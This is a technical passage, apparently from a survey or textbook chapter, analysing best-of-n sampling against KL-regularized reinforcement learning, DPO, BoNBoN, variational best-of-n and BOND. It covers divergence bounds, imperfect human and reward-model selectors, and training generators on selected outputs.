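Yang and colleagues sought a general reason why best-of-n competes so well with reinforcement learning, and found one for very long outputs. In their model, the generator draws each of m tokens independently from one fixed distribution, and the reward is a sum of per-token scores. The number of sampled outputs grows exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ), so the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base model is at most ln n = mδ, or δ nats per token.

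The proof compares token frequencies. As m grows, the share of each token in the winning output approaches its share under the tilted model, so the two methods earn the same average reward per token. A model that stays within the divergence limit and falls short of the optimal reward by ε can be at most ε/β nats from the tilted model, which follows from the identity given earlier. Yang and colleagues conclude that

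KL(best-of-n ‖ tilt) / m → 0.

The result shows only that the KL divergence per token, which is the total divided by m, goes to zero as m grows. The abstract describes the two distributions as close in KL divergence, which suggests more than that. A rough calculation indicates that the total divergence grows like half the logarithm of m. The total reward of a tilted output varies from draw to draw by an amount proportional to √m, while the highest reward among exp(mδ) draws varies by a roughly constant amount, so the best-of-n outputs occupy an ever smaller part of the tilted model's range of rewards.

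The required number of draws is also far above the 8 or 64 that a developer might use for replies of several hundred tokens. At 0.05 nats per token, a reply of 200 tokens needs about 22,000 draws and one of 400 tokens needs 485 million. If n stays fixed while m grows, even substantial differences vanish when divided by m.

Under these assumptions, the tilted model still draws its tokens independently, but best-of-n does not. Yang and colleagues show this with two-token outputs and n = 2. The highest-scoring token has a base probability of 20%. After selection, it appears in each position 33.4% of the time. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both 11.2% of the time, but it actually does so 7.8% of the time. An output with one such token already wins most comparisons, so selection favors a second one less.

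Yang and colleagues also compared the two methods numerically, using randomly generated base models and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted model for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, the difference stayed below 0.5 nats. The first result depends on how they generated the rewards, because normally distributed scores leave a difference of 0.20 nats at n = 8 however many outputs there are.

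Language models do not draw tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the per-token result to generators in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. The reward must still split into local terms, each depending on neighboring contexts. A penalty for repeating a word can be written this way, but a judgment of whether an argument is coherent cannot. The proof also assumes that the generator can reach any context from any other and starts from its long-run distribution over contexts, whereas an actual reply starts at the prompt and ends at a stop marker.

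For finite n, Mroueh offers a bound on the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted model when rewards lie between −M and M. With n = exp(Δ), the bound is

√(2π) · (M/β) · (e^(2M/β) − 1) · e^(−Δ/2).

This bound does not establish that the two methods converge, even though its last factor shrinks as n grows. A tilted model is at most 2M/β nats from its base, so 2M/β must be at least Δ, and the exponential in the middle then grows faster than the last factor shrinks. At n = 8 the bound is at least 6.4 nats, five times the divergence of best-of-eight from the base model, and it rises as n increases.

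### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n removes the mismatch with raw scores by picking among its n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). It approaches ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks to zero and the base model as β grows. For any fixed β, its distribution approaches exponential tilting with the same β as n increases.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a limit on the remaining difference. For rewards between 0 and 1,

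KL(tilt ‖ soft best-of-n) ≤ (1/n) · sinh²(1/(2β)),

where sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. The shortfall in average reward, as a share of the optimal reward, also falls at least as fast as 1/n. Unlike the results for long outputs, the theorem requires no assumption about how tokens depend on one another or how the reward breaks up.

The number of draws the bound requires rises steeply as β falls. About 140 draws guarantee a difference of at most 0.01 nats at β = 0.5, but the same guarantee takes about 27,000 at β = 1/7. The bound becomes infinite as β approaches zero, so it gives no information about ordinary best-of-n.

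These figures are guarantees, and fewer draws may be enough. A simple case contradicts the paper's claim that the 1/n rate cannot be improved. If two outputs are equally likely and β is set so that tilting gives the better one a probability of 75%, soft best-of-two gives it 62.5% and soft best-of-four gives it 69.4%. Doubling n therefore cuts the divergence from 0.035 to 0.008 nats, by more than a factor of four. For large n, the error in the probability is proportional to 1/n. The KL divergence is roughly proportional to the square of a small error, so it shrinks as 1/n² in this case. The 1/n bound is still a valid upper limit.

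### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, aims at the tilted distribution without training a separate reward model. Gui and colleagues describe it as a contrastive method, because it trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected output. It relies on the equation r(y) = β ln(tilt(y)/base(y)) + β ln Z from the start of this section. When two outputs to the same prompt are compared, the unknown β ln Z cancels, so the difference in reward depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO inserts that difference into the loss used for reward models and minimizes

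−ln σ( β ln[π(preferred)/base(preferred)] − β ln[π(rejected)/base(rejected)] ).

If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic rule that the DPO loss assumes, the loss has its minimum at the same exponentially tilted distribution that is optimal for KL-regularized reinforcement learning. If people always prefer the same output of a pair, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log-ratios widens, so no finite gap minimizes it for any β. Even under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO tilts by a reward measured in log-odds rather than by the log quantile, so a DPO model trained with β = 1/7 is generally not a copy of best-of-eight.

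## Choosing n when the selector is a person or an imperfect stand-in

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n assumes that the selector always picks the best of the n outputs, but people and reward models both make mistakes. A person's random mistakes bring the distribution of selected outputs closer to the base model's, which lowers both the divergence and the quality. If a reward model misjudges a text the same way every time, the divergence stays at the value the formula gives and only the quality falls.

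### A person who is right three times out of four

Suppose a person compares two outputs and picks the better one with probability 0.75, however close the two are. The quantile of the better output has density 2u and that of the worse one 2(1−u), so the winner's density is

0.75 · 2u + 0.25 · 2(1−u) = 0.5 + u.

An output at the top of the ranking becomes 1.5 times as likely instead of twice, and one at the bottom keeps half its probability instead of losing all of it. Averaging ln(0.5 + u) over this density gives a KL divergence of 0.043 nats, compared with 0.193 for a perfect selector. The win rate falls from 66.7% to 58.3%.

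The mistakes halve the gain in win rate but reduce the divergence by more than three-quarters. If the person is right with probability p, the win rate is 1/2 + (2p−1)/6, while the divergence is roughly (2p−1)²/6, which shrinks faster as p falls toward 1/2. No model 0.043 nats from its base can win more than 58.4% of comparisons, so this person's win rate is close to the maximum for that divergence, and the mistakes mostly waste draws and reading time.

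The same person could choose among more outputs by holding a knockout tournament. The winner of a four-output tournament beats a base-model output 66.3% of the time, slightly less often than the winner of a single perfect comparison. With eight outputs, the win rate is 73.4%, compared with 88.9% for perfect selection. Each round multiplies the probability of the top-ranked outputs by 1.5, so the divergence keeps growing as the tournament gets larger, but more slowly than the formula predicts.

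### Choice in proportion to exp(reward)

A fixed error rate is unrealistic because people confuse similar outputs more often than very different ones. The usual model assigns each output a reward r and assumes that a person picks it with probability proportional to exp(r). With two options this is the Bradley–Terry rule, and with more it is Luce's choice rule, which the Plackett–Luce model extends to full rankings. Choosing this way is equivalent to soft best-of-n with β = 1, so as the number of options grows, the distribution of winners approaches the exponential tilting of the base model by r.

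In the bread example with rewards 0, 1 and 2, such tilting gives the plain explanation a share of 53%. A person who sees 100 replies at once picks it about as often. The 50 or so replies that say "it dries out" have a total weight of 50, the 30 textbook explanations 82 and the 20 plain ones 148. With 1,000 replies the share is still 53%, because the numbers of poor and good replies grow in the same proportion. The KL divergence therefore levels off at 0.32 nats. With a perfect selector, which would eventually always find the plain explanation, it would reach ln 5, or 1.61 nats.

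When rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, such a person picks the better of two random outputs about 73% of the time. As the person sees more outputs, the divergence approaches 0.5 nats and the win rate approaches 76%. A perfect selector exceeds both with four outputs.

Aminian and colleagues bound the divergence using only the range of the rewards. If the highest and lowest rewards differ by R, the choice rule multiplies an output's probability by at most n/(1 + (n−1)e^(−R)), so the divergence stays below R nats for every n. This bound can be very loose. For rewards spread evenly over a range of 2, the divergence never gets far above 0.15 nats.

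The leveling-off depends on treating every copy as a separate option. A person who saw 50 versions of "it dries out" would probably dismiss them together and then find the plain explanation more often than the rule predicts. The tournament does not level off, although its judge makes about as many mistakes per pair, so a person's accuracy on pairs is not enough to predict what happens at n = 64.

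### What a model learns from the choices

Users of the image generator Midjourney receive four pictures per request and can enlarge the one they like, and the dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, study what happens when developers train new generators on such data. In their model, a generator draws K outputs, a person picks one by the exponential rule, and the next generator reproduces the distribution of picks exactly. The probability of an output x changes by the factor

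H(x) = E[ K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_{K−1})) ],

where the average is over the K−1 competing outputs. This factor is always below K, so a small K limits how far one round can move the generator.

For very large K, t rounds with the same rewards have the same effect as KL-regularized training from the first generator with β = 1/t. In the bread example, the share of plain explanations rises from 20% to 53%, then to 80% and 93%. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that, for any K of at least 2, each round raises the average of e^r by at least

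((K−1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where r* is the highest reward. The variance shrinks to zero over the rounds, and the generator ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward, provided that the first generator gave them some positive probability. Among those outputs, the original proportions survive. The final divergence from the first generator is therefore the logarithm of one over their original share, whatever K was.

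Mixing in reference data from the first generator at every round can prevent this collapse. Let λ be the ratio of chosen outputs to reference data. If λ is below 1/(K−1), the divergence never exceeds −ln(1 − λ(K−1)) nats, regardless of the number of rounds. With K = 4 and one chosen picture for every four reference pictures, the limit is 1.39 nats.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with an image classifier in place of people. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 pictures and the choice rule kept 2,500 for retraining. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's highest class probability, whatever the class, the class proportions still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier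 is more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real pictures at λ = 1/2 kept the class proportions roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before leveling off. The theorem does not cover that mixture for any K above 2, so the stability is an experimental finding.

### Choosers with different tastes

When many people choose, the training data mix their preferences. Suppose half the readers in the bread example prefer the plain explanation to the textbook one, the other half prefer the textbook one, and everyone ranks "it dries out" last. If each person always picks their favorite of eight replies, the kept replies are 44% plain, 55% textbook and 0.4% "it dries out". A model trained on them learns to avoid "it dries out", but it gives each reader the explanation they prefer only about half the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.67 nats, whereas training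 on either group's choices alone would have produced about 1 nat or more.

Completely opposed tastes can cancel out. If half the choosers want the longest of two replies and half want the shortest, the average of 2u and 2(1−u) is 1, so the model does not change. With eight replies, the winners cluster at both extremes, and the KL divergence is 0.52 nats even if everyone chooses without error. Everyone's win rate is still 50%, because each person gets a very good reply half the time and a very bad one otherwise.

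A reward model trained on the same people's comparisons would pool their tastes before selecting. In the long-or-short case, people would split evenly on every pair, so the reward model would learn no preference about length. Where people agree on some qualities and differ on others, it would favor outputs acceptable to most of them. Training the generator on the reward model's picks therefore tends to remove variety that training on each person's own picks would preserve. Under either method, the generator can suit each user's taste only if the prompt contains some information about that user.

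The choosers may also be unrepresentative. Ferbach and colleagues point to the image dataset Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, whose raters came mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic backgrounds, according to its documentation. Others may be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports CIFAR-10 experiments in which adding a limited amount of real data did not protect a generator from maliciously chosen samples.

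Tastes can also shift toward whatever the generator produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) model this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* by moving the choosers' preferences toward the average output after every round. Without reference data, an output with a large enough head start can take over both the generator and the preferences, even if people originally liked another output just as much. They prove that with enough reference data, the process always reaches the same end state. According to their summary, earlier work by Zhao and colleagues found that reference data also stabilizes training when choosers have different but fixed tastes.

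### Learning a reward model from the winners

Developers often use best-of-n choices to train the reward model itself, by pairing each winner with a rejected output. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what scores such a model learns. In their simplest case, the selector ranks perfectly and the rejected output is a fresh draw from the base model. The usual loss for reward models then has its minimum at

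r(y) = ln( winner(y) / base(y) ) + constant.

Without ties, this log-ratio is (n−1)·ln u plus a constant. Best-of-n exactly solves a KL-regularized problem with this log-quantile reward. The learned scores rank outputs as the selector does, but the gaps between scores depend on n and the base model, because perfect choices reveal only ranks. Imperfect choices also carry information about how much better one output is than another. If people choose among many options with probability proportional to exp(r), the log-ratio approaches r plus a constant.

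In practice, developers usually take the rejected output from the same batch as the winner, choosing either a random one or the worst. The winner then always has the higher true reward, so the loss has no minimum unless the developer limits the scores, as with DPO on perfectly consistent choices. Pukdee and colleagues show that, with limited scores, the result approaches the simpler case as n grows.

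A larger n widens the gaps between outputs, which makes each label more informative. The gap between an output at the median and one at the 90th percentile is 0.59 for n = 2 and 4.1 for n = 8. But the winner comes from the lower half of the ranking in only 0.4% of batches of eight, compared with a quarter of batches of two, so with a larger n the reward model is trained on few comparisons among mediocre outputs. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger n when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating outputs is the bottleneck.

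### When the reward model is the selector

Suppose a reward model's scores and the true quality, as careful human judges would measure it, both follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.7. The output that the reward model picks from 16 scores 1.77 standard deviations above average on the reward model. Its true quality is 0.7 times as far above average, or 1.24 standard deviations. Its win rate is 94% according to the reward model but only about 83% according to the judges. A perfect selector would do slightly better with six outputs.

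The formula gives a KL divergence of 1.84 nats for 16 draws, and this is the actual divergence whether the correlation is 1 or 0, even though selection achieves nothing at 0. The formula requires only that the selector rank outputs consistently, which even a reward model that prefers long replies for no good reason does.

If the selector were a person with the same correlation of 0.7, but whose errors were random, new at every reading and unrelated to the text, the winner's true quality would have the same distribution as before and the divergence would be only about 0.80 nats. The reward model's divergence is about one nat higher because the generator also learns the reward model's peculiarities. Two generators could therefore please human judges equally even though one has more than twice the other's divergence from the base model.

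In this example, true quality keeps rising with n. It can also rise and then fall, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found with trained reward models. A simple case is a reward model that ranks outputs perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 contains something that earns it a top score although it is actually among the worst. If many different texts have this flaw, so that ties play no role, the result for different n is:

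| n | KL(winner ‖ base), nats | Win rate by the reward model | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 92.4% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 77.1% |
| 1000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 36.8% |

A batch of 16 rarely contains a flawed output, but a batch of 1,000 contains at least one 63% of the time, and the reward model then selects a flawed one.

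This reward model misranks only 0.2% of random pairs. The one with a correlation of 0.7 misranks 25%, yet it never becomes harmful at large n. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how large n can safely be, because the errors that matter are among outputs with very high scores, which random pairs seldom include.

### Why analyses of large n disagree

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge best-of-n by the average true reward of its outputs, on a scale from 0 to R. They measure the reward model's error by ε², the average squared difference between its scores and the true rewards over base-model outputs. The standard of comparison is some better model that the developer would like to match. Its coverage C is the average, over its own outputs, of its probability divided by the base model's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n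 falls short of the better model by at most

R·C/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term shrinks with n because larger batches are more likely to contain good outputs. The second grows because larger batches include rarer outputs, where the reward model's errors may be larger. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward model could be wrong by 0.5 on one output in 100 and right about all others. At n = 100, 63% of batches would contain such an output.

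The best n balances the two terms, which leaves a shortfall proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n cannot do better in general, while their algorithm, *InferenceTimePessimism*, achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. For ε = 0.01, the shortfalls are 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm accepts an output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, so one extreme score has limited influence. In tests on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the algorithm's did not fall.

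Their negative result has an exception when the better model never makes any output vastly more likely than the base model does. Best-of-n then achieves a shortfall proportional to ε, up to a logarithm. Suppose the developer wants to match what a perfect selector would get from m draws. That target multiplies no probability by more than m, and its coverage is m²/(2m−1), or roughly m/2. For m = 8, the maximum multiplier is 8 and the coverage is 4.3, so the exception applies with little loss. Best-of-n is at a disadvantage mainly when the target concentrates on outputs that the base model almost never produces.

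*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion than the earlier paper, which Block also co-wrote, by judging win rate instead of average reward. It measures the reward model's error as the share of random pairs of base-model outputs that the reward model orders wrongly, counting each tie as half an error. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among all methods that only sample outputs and score them.

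The conclusions differ because rare outputs can affect an average far more than a win rate. If one output in 10,000 is worth 1,000 points and all others are worth less than one, raising its share to 1% adds about 10 points to the average reward but at most one percentage point to the win rate. The examples in which best-of-n looks bad on average reward depend on such outputs. Sriraman and Block also point out that rescaling the scores changes the squared error but not which output best-of-n selects, so pairwise error suits the method better. For pass/fail tasks the criteria are effectively the same, and both papers find tuned best-of-n optimal.

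Win rate seems the better criterion for ordinary chat replies, since people's comparisons rarely show more than how they rank the replies. It is less suitable when some failures are much worse than others, because a loss caused by a clumsy phrase counts as much as one caused by dangerous medical advice.

Neither paper says that a larger n is always better. Sriraman and Block's bound also worsens roughly in proportion to n times the pairwise error. They propose drawing N outputs and returning a random one from the top 1/M by score, which increases any output's probability by a factor of at most about M, however large N is. In the example with flawed outputs, this method with M = 32 has a true win rate of about 95% for all large N, while best-of-n falls to 37% by n = 1000. Sriraman and Block prove their results mathematically and do not test the method on language models.

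Aminian and colleagues recommend a different remedy, soft best-of-n. They had a one-billion-parameter language model answer prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, drew up to 256 replies per prompt, and used another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, the replies chosen by ordinary best-of-n became less harmless at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. But the differences were small, with all scores within a few hundredths of 0.5.

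Their theory compares upper bounds on the shortfall of the two methods. Ordinary best-of-n has the smaller bound when the reward model is accurate, but the soft version can have the smaller bound when it is inaccurate. A smaller upper bound does not prove that a method performs better. The bounds also include the reciprocal of the base model's probability of producing a top-scoring output, which is so large for most free text that the bounds guarantee nothing.

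### Choosing n with held-out human judgments

Developers have to find n by experiment, because these bounds leave out constants and depend on errors that nobody has measured. For the reward model with a correlation of 0.7, Sriraman and Block's bound already allows a total loss at about n = 4, although selection keeps helping well beyond that.

One way to compare values of n is to draw 64 outputs for each of several hundred new prompts and have the reward model score them all. The highest-scoring outputs among the first four, the first 16 and all 64 are the winners for n = 4, 16 and 64. Human judges then compare each winner with a fresh base-model output without knowing which is which. These judges should not be the people whose comparisons trained the reward model, or the results may reflect their personal tastes. If a person selects the winners instead of a reward model, that person should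 not be a judge either.

If the judges can rate all 64 outputs for some prompts, those ratings cover every n up to 64. The output that the reward model ranks j-th from the bottom wins a random batch of n with probability

C(j−1, n−1) / C(64, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the human ratings with these weights gives the expected true quality for each n without any further draws.

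The resulting curve is often flat near its peak. With 400 judgments, a win rate near 93% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish between n = 16, 32 and 64 in the table above. The sensible choice is then the smallest n that is not clearly worse than the best, because it needs fewer samples and exposes the developer to fewer of the reward model's mistakes.

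Reading the comparisons that the winners lost can reveal more than the win rate. In the same example, flawed outputs would win about six of 400 batches at n = 16 and about 25 at n = 64. A reader would notice the pattern even though the win rates are nearly equal. The best n may also depend on the kind of prompt, since a reward model can be reliable on summaries and easy to exploit on mathematics.

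After choosing n, the developer should measure the final win rate on a different set of prompts, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high.

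## Training a generator on the winners

Fine-tuning on the winners alone is the simplest way to train best-of-n selection into a generator, but in published comparisons it has captured little of the gain. Training that also uses the losing outputs captures more. The generator may drift toward longer or more uniform replies, and KL divergence can miss that drift.

### Fine-tuning on the winners alone

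The loss is the ordinary one for supervised fine-tuning. If π is the model in training, it is the average of −ln π(y) over the winning outputs y. Sessa and colleagues point out that minimizing this loss also minimizes the KL divergence from the winners' distribution to the model:

KL(winner ‖ π) = E_winner[ln winner(y)] − E_winner[ln π(y)].

Training cannot change the first term, so when the loss falls, the divergence falls by the same amount. In the bread example with eight draws, the base model starts with a loss of 1.54 nats, and a perfect copy of best-of-eight has a loss of 0.47 nats. The difference, 1.07 nats, is the KL divergence of best-of-eight from the base model.

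With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this loss would reproduce the selection exactly, but in practice the signal is weak. If no replies tie, training on best-of-eight winners can lower the loss by at most 1.20 nats per reply, whatever the reply's length. For a 200-token reply, that is 0.006 nats per token, far less than the ordinary variation in wording. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the base model when they trained on best-of-eight winners. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) also found that this loss gave a poor trade-off between reward and divergence from the base model.

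Discarding the losers makes the problem worse. Training on a winner that opens with a greeting makes greetings more likely, even if all seven losers opened the same way. Such accidents average out over many prompts, but comparing winner and loser would remove them immediately. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) adds that a model can overfit a finite pool of selected samples. It describes an alternative that keeps drawing fresh samples from the model during training and minimizes the same kind of divergence on them, weighting each sample by its probability under the target divided by its probability under the model. As the model improves, more of these samples pass the checker.

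The training set also depends on whether the developer keeps the highest-scoring output for each prompt or the top K outputs across all prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the two rules are the same for a single prompt when K = 1. They differ over many prompts because the top-K rule takes more outputs from prompts whose outputs all score well.

Keeping every output that a checker passes has a similar effect. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, drew 192 attempts at each of 100 counting problems from a four-billion-parameter base model and kept the correct ones. About a third of the problems were hard, but only 595 of the 7,961 kept solutions came from them.

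### Why the fitted model spreads its probability

KL(winner ‖ π) heavily penalizes a model for missing any common kind of winner. A model that cannot match the winners' distribution exactly therefore spreads its probability over all of it, including the gaps between its peaks.

Suppose 49% of winners are short replies in plain words and 49% are long replies in technical terms. The other two combinations win 1% of the time each. Suppose also that the model has to choose length and vocabulary independently. The best fit then depends on the direction of the divergence:

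| Reply | Winners | Best fit by KL(winner ‖ π) | Best fit by KL(π ‖ winner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and plain | 49% | 25% | 95% |
| Long and technical | 49% | 25% | below 0.1% |
| The two poor combinations | 2% | 50% | 5% |

The first fit keeps both good styles but gives a poor reply half the time. The second nearly always gives a good reply but uses only one of the styles, and it could equally well have settled on the other. The effect is milder in real language models because they can link vocabulary to length, but with limited data and short training they still fit imperfectly in the same two ways.

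### A 2026 test of learning from failures

Chaudhry compared fine-tuning on correct samples with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also uses incorrect ones. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt, eight in this case, and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It raises the probability of answers above the average and lowers that of answers below it. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

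On prompts of mixed difficulty, fine-tuning and GRPO both used 19,200 sampled answers. Chaudhry tried nine settings for each fine-tuning variant but only one recipe for GRPO. When the models always chose the most likely next token, accuracy on new problems was 67.3% for the base model, 69.6% after fine-tuning and 78.8% after GRPO. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems.

Fine-tuning raised the model's average accuracy over eight randomly sampled attempts from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, depending on the prompts. But a control model rewarded just for stating a final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3%, so better formatting could explain the whole improvement.

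The experiment does not isolate the value of failed samples, because GRPO also drew fresh answers from the current model at every step. It covers one artificial task and one model, with three runs per condition. It does show that fine-tuning on a fixed set of successes may still fail even with careful tuning.

### Setting the best output against the worst

BoNBoN, the training method of Gui and colleagues, uses both the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs of each batch. It compares how far training has moved each of them from its base probability:

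gap = ln[π(best)/base(best)] − ln[π(worst)/base(worst)].

DPO uses the same quantity but sets no limit on it when the selector is consistent, whereas BoNBoN aims at a fixed value. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at reward quantile u by n·u^(n−1), so the gap in a perfect copy is n−1 times the difference in ln u. On average, ln u is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average gap is therefore

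G = (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)),

which is 1 for n = 2, 5.5 for n = 4 and 18.15 for n = 8. The contrastive loss is the average of (gap − G)². It has the form of IPO, a relative of DPO whose coefficient developers normally tune by hand. Here the coefficient is fixed at 1/(2G), or 0.0275 for n = 8.

This loss alone doesn't show whether the winner has become more likely. In a perfect copy of best-of-eight, the log-probability of winners rises by 1.2 nats on average and that of the worst outputs falls by 16.9. But the loss is also zero if the winner's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the worst output's falls by 28.15, which makes the winner about 22,000 times less likely. The probability taken from both has to go to other outputs, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long responses.

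BoNBoN prevents this by adding the loss for fine-tuning on winners:

α · E[−ln π(best)] + (1−α) · E[(gap − G)²].

Gui and colleagues set α to 0.005 so that the two terms would contribute about equally. The best-of-n distribution minimizes the first term but not the second, although they state that it minimizes both. G is only the average gap, and even in a perfect copy the gap varies from batch to batch, which the squared loss penalizes.

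For n = 2 and no ties, a perfect copy of best-of-n has a contrastive loss of 1, the same as the untrained base model. Multiplying base probabilities by a factor proportional to exp(2u) reduces the loss to one third. For n = 8, a perfect copy has a loss of 74. A generator that draws evenly from the upper half of the ranking, and almost never from the lower half, can reduce the loss to 2.6, though it wins only 75% of comparisons with the base model, while a perfect copy wins 89%. The winners' term is therefore needed both to keep the target close to best-of-n and to stop winners from becoming less likely. Training usually stops long before either term reaches its minimum, so only an experiment can show how well the combination works.

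### The BoNBoN experiment

Gui and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on Pythia 2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used two tasks, replying helpfully and harmlessly in a dialogue (about 107,000 training dialogues) and summarizing Reddit posts (about 15,000 prompts). For both tasks, they first fine-tuned the model on responses that people had preferred to get the base model.

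An existing reward model then replaced human judgment throughout. It relabeled the original preference pairs, picked the best and worst outputs, and determined the final win rates. The results therefore show how well each method learned this reward model's preferences, but give little evidence of whether people would have liked the replies.

Gui and colleagues compared BoNBoN with DPO and IPO, each at several regularization strengths. They trained DPO and IPO on the original preference pairs and also on the best and worst of eight new samples. BoNBoN used between two and eight samples per prompt.

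For a given win rate, BoNBoN changed the replies less than any other method tested. DPO and IPO could match its win rates, but only at settings that changed the replies much more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. Gui and colleagues print sample replies for comparison from models that all had win rates of around 85%. That is close to the 85.7% that perfect best-of-six would achieve, while perfect best-of-eight would reach 88.9%.

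This growth in length was not apparent from the estimated KL divergence. Estimation error may be partly responsible, since Gui and colleagues note that the divergence is difficult to measure from a finite sample. But even the exact divergence could be small. Suppose one base-model reply in ten is at least twice the usual length. Users would immediately notice if that share rose to one half, yet with nothing else changed, the divergence would be only 0.51 nats, less than half that of best-of-eight.

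Training on the best and worst samples from the base model worked much better than training on the original pairs, whose responses came from other models. Making the coefficient five times larger or smaller than the calculated value generally lowered the win rate or made replies longer.

A developer could also pair stored winners with fresh outputs from the current model, using the fresh outputs as losers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) proves that DPO on such pairs behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the winners, with an added penalty for moving away from the base model. This is probably because lowering the probability of a model's own random samples has almost no net effect. Training on these pairs therefore loses most of the benefit of contrasting winners with losers, and the quality of the stored winners limits what the model can learn.

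### Matching the distribution with a policy gradient

Variational best-of-n, the method of Amini and colleagues, minimizes KL(π ‖ winner), the opposite direction from fine-tuning on winners. The model in training generates outputs, and each output receives a score that depends on its reward quantile and on how far its probability has already moved. Without ties, the score is

ln u − (1/(n−1)) · ln[π(y)/base(y)].

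The first term is the log-quantile reward that makes best-of-n an exact solution of KL-regularized training. A policy-gradient step makes outputs that score above average more likely and the rest less likely.

Suppose n = 8 and the model produces a reply at quantile 0.9 twice as often as the base model does. That reply scores −0.105 − 0.099 = −0.204. A median reply whose probability has not changed scores −0.693. In a perfect copy of best-of-eight, every output would score −0.297, and the average step would be zero. If the current average score is near −0.297, training makes the 0.9-quantile reply more likely and the median reply less likely, and both changes move the model toward the best-of-eight target.

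The exact quantile is unknown, so the developer estimates it by drawing M base-model outputs for the same prompt, scoring them and counting how many the new output beats. Amini and colleagues drew and scored the base-model outputs before training began. In this method n is only a setting, so moving from best-of-8 to best-of-100 requires no further draws, whereas fine-tuning on best-of-100 winners would need 100 draws per prompt.

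Amini and colleagues tested how large M should be by comparing quantile estimates from M samples with estimates from 600 samples, on 5,000 prompts. A statistical test detected a difference on 4% of prompts for M = 20, 0.06% for M = 200 and none for M = 250. This is weak evidence that a small M is enough, because the test flagged only 6% of prompts even with five samples. For a more useful comparison, they trained models with different values of M at n = 10. Reward and win rate at M = 32 were already competitive with those at larger M, and preparing the 32 samples per prompt took ten minutes on one graphics processor.

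Errors in the estimated quantile have a larger effect as n grows. With M = 200, the estimate for an output at quantile 0.9 has a standard error of about 0.021. The logarithm of the best-of-n probability includes the term (n−1)·ln u, so this error shifts it by about 0.16 nats at n = 8 and by 2.3 nats at n = 100.

Amini and colleagues first compared the methods on movie reviews, where a small model continued a review in a positive tone. They looked for models that no other trained model beat on both reward and divergence. Variational best-of-n produced half of these, whether they measured success by win rate or average reward. DPO produced 42% by win rate but only 10% by average reward. BoNBoN produced 4% by win rate and 7% by average reward. These shares depend partly on which settings the researchers tried for each method.

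They then trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, with n = 100, and scored the summaries with a larger reward model that was not used in training. At sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, variational best-of-n had clearly higher raw scores than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. At 0.75 and 1 the two were about equal, while the average rewards of DPO and BoNBoN fell sharply, to near or below those of the base model.

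The best-of-n target depends on the temperature at which the base model drew the candidates, so a generator that copies it faithfully should reach the winners' quality when sampled at that same temperature. Good results at a low temperature show only that the generator's most likely outputs are good.

### BOND's mixture of both directions

BOND, by Sessa and colleagues, minimizes a weighted sum of the two divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence:

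(1−w) · KL(winner ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ winner).

Each training step combines fine-tuning on best-of-n winners with a policy-gradient update on the model's own outputs. In the table of short and long replies, the fine-tuning penalizes the model for losing one of the good styles, and the policy-gradient update penalizes it for producing the poor combinations.

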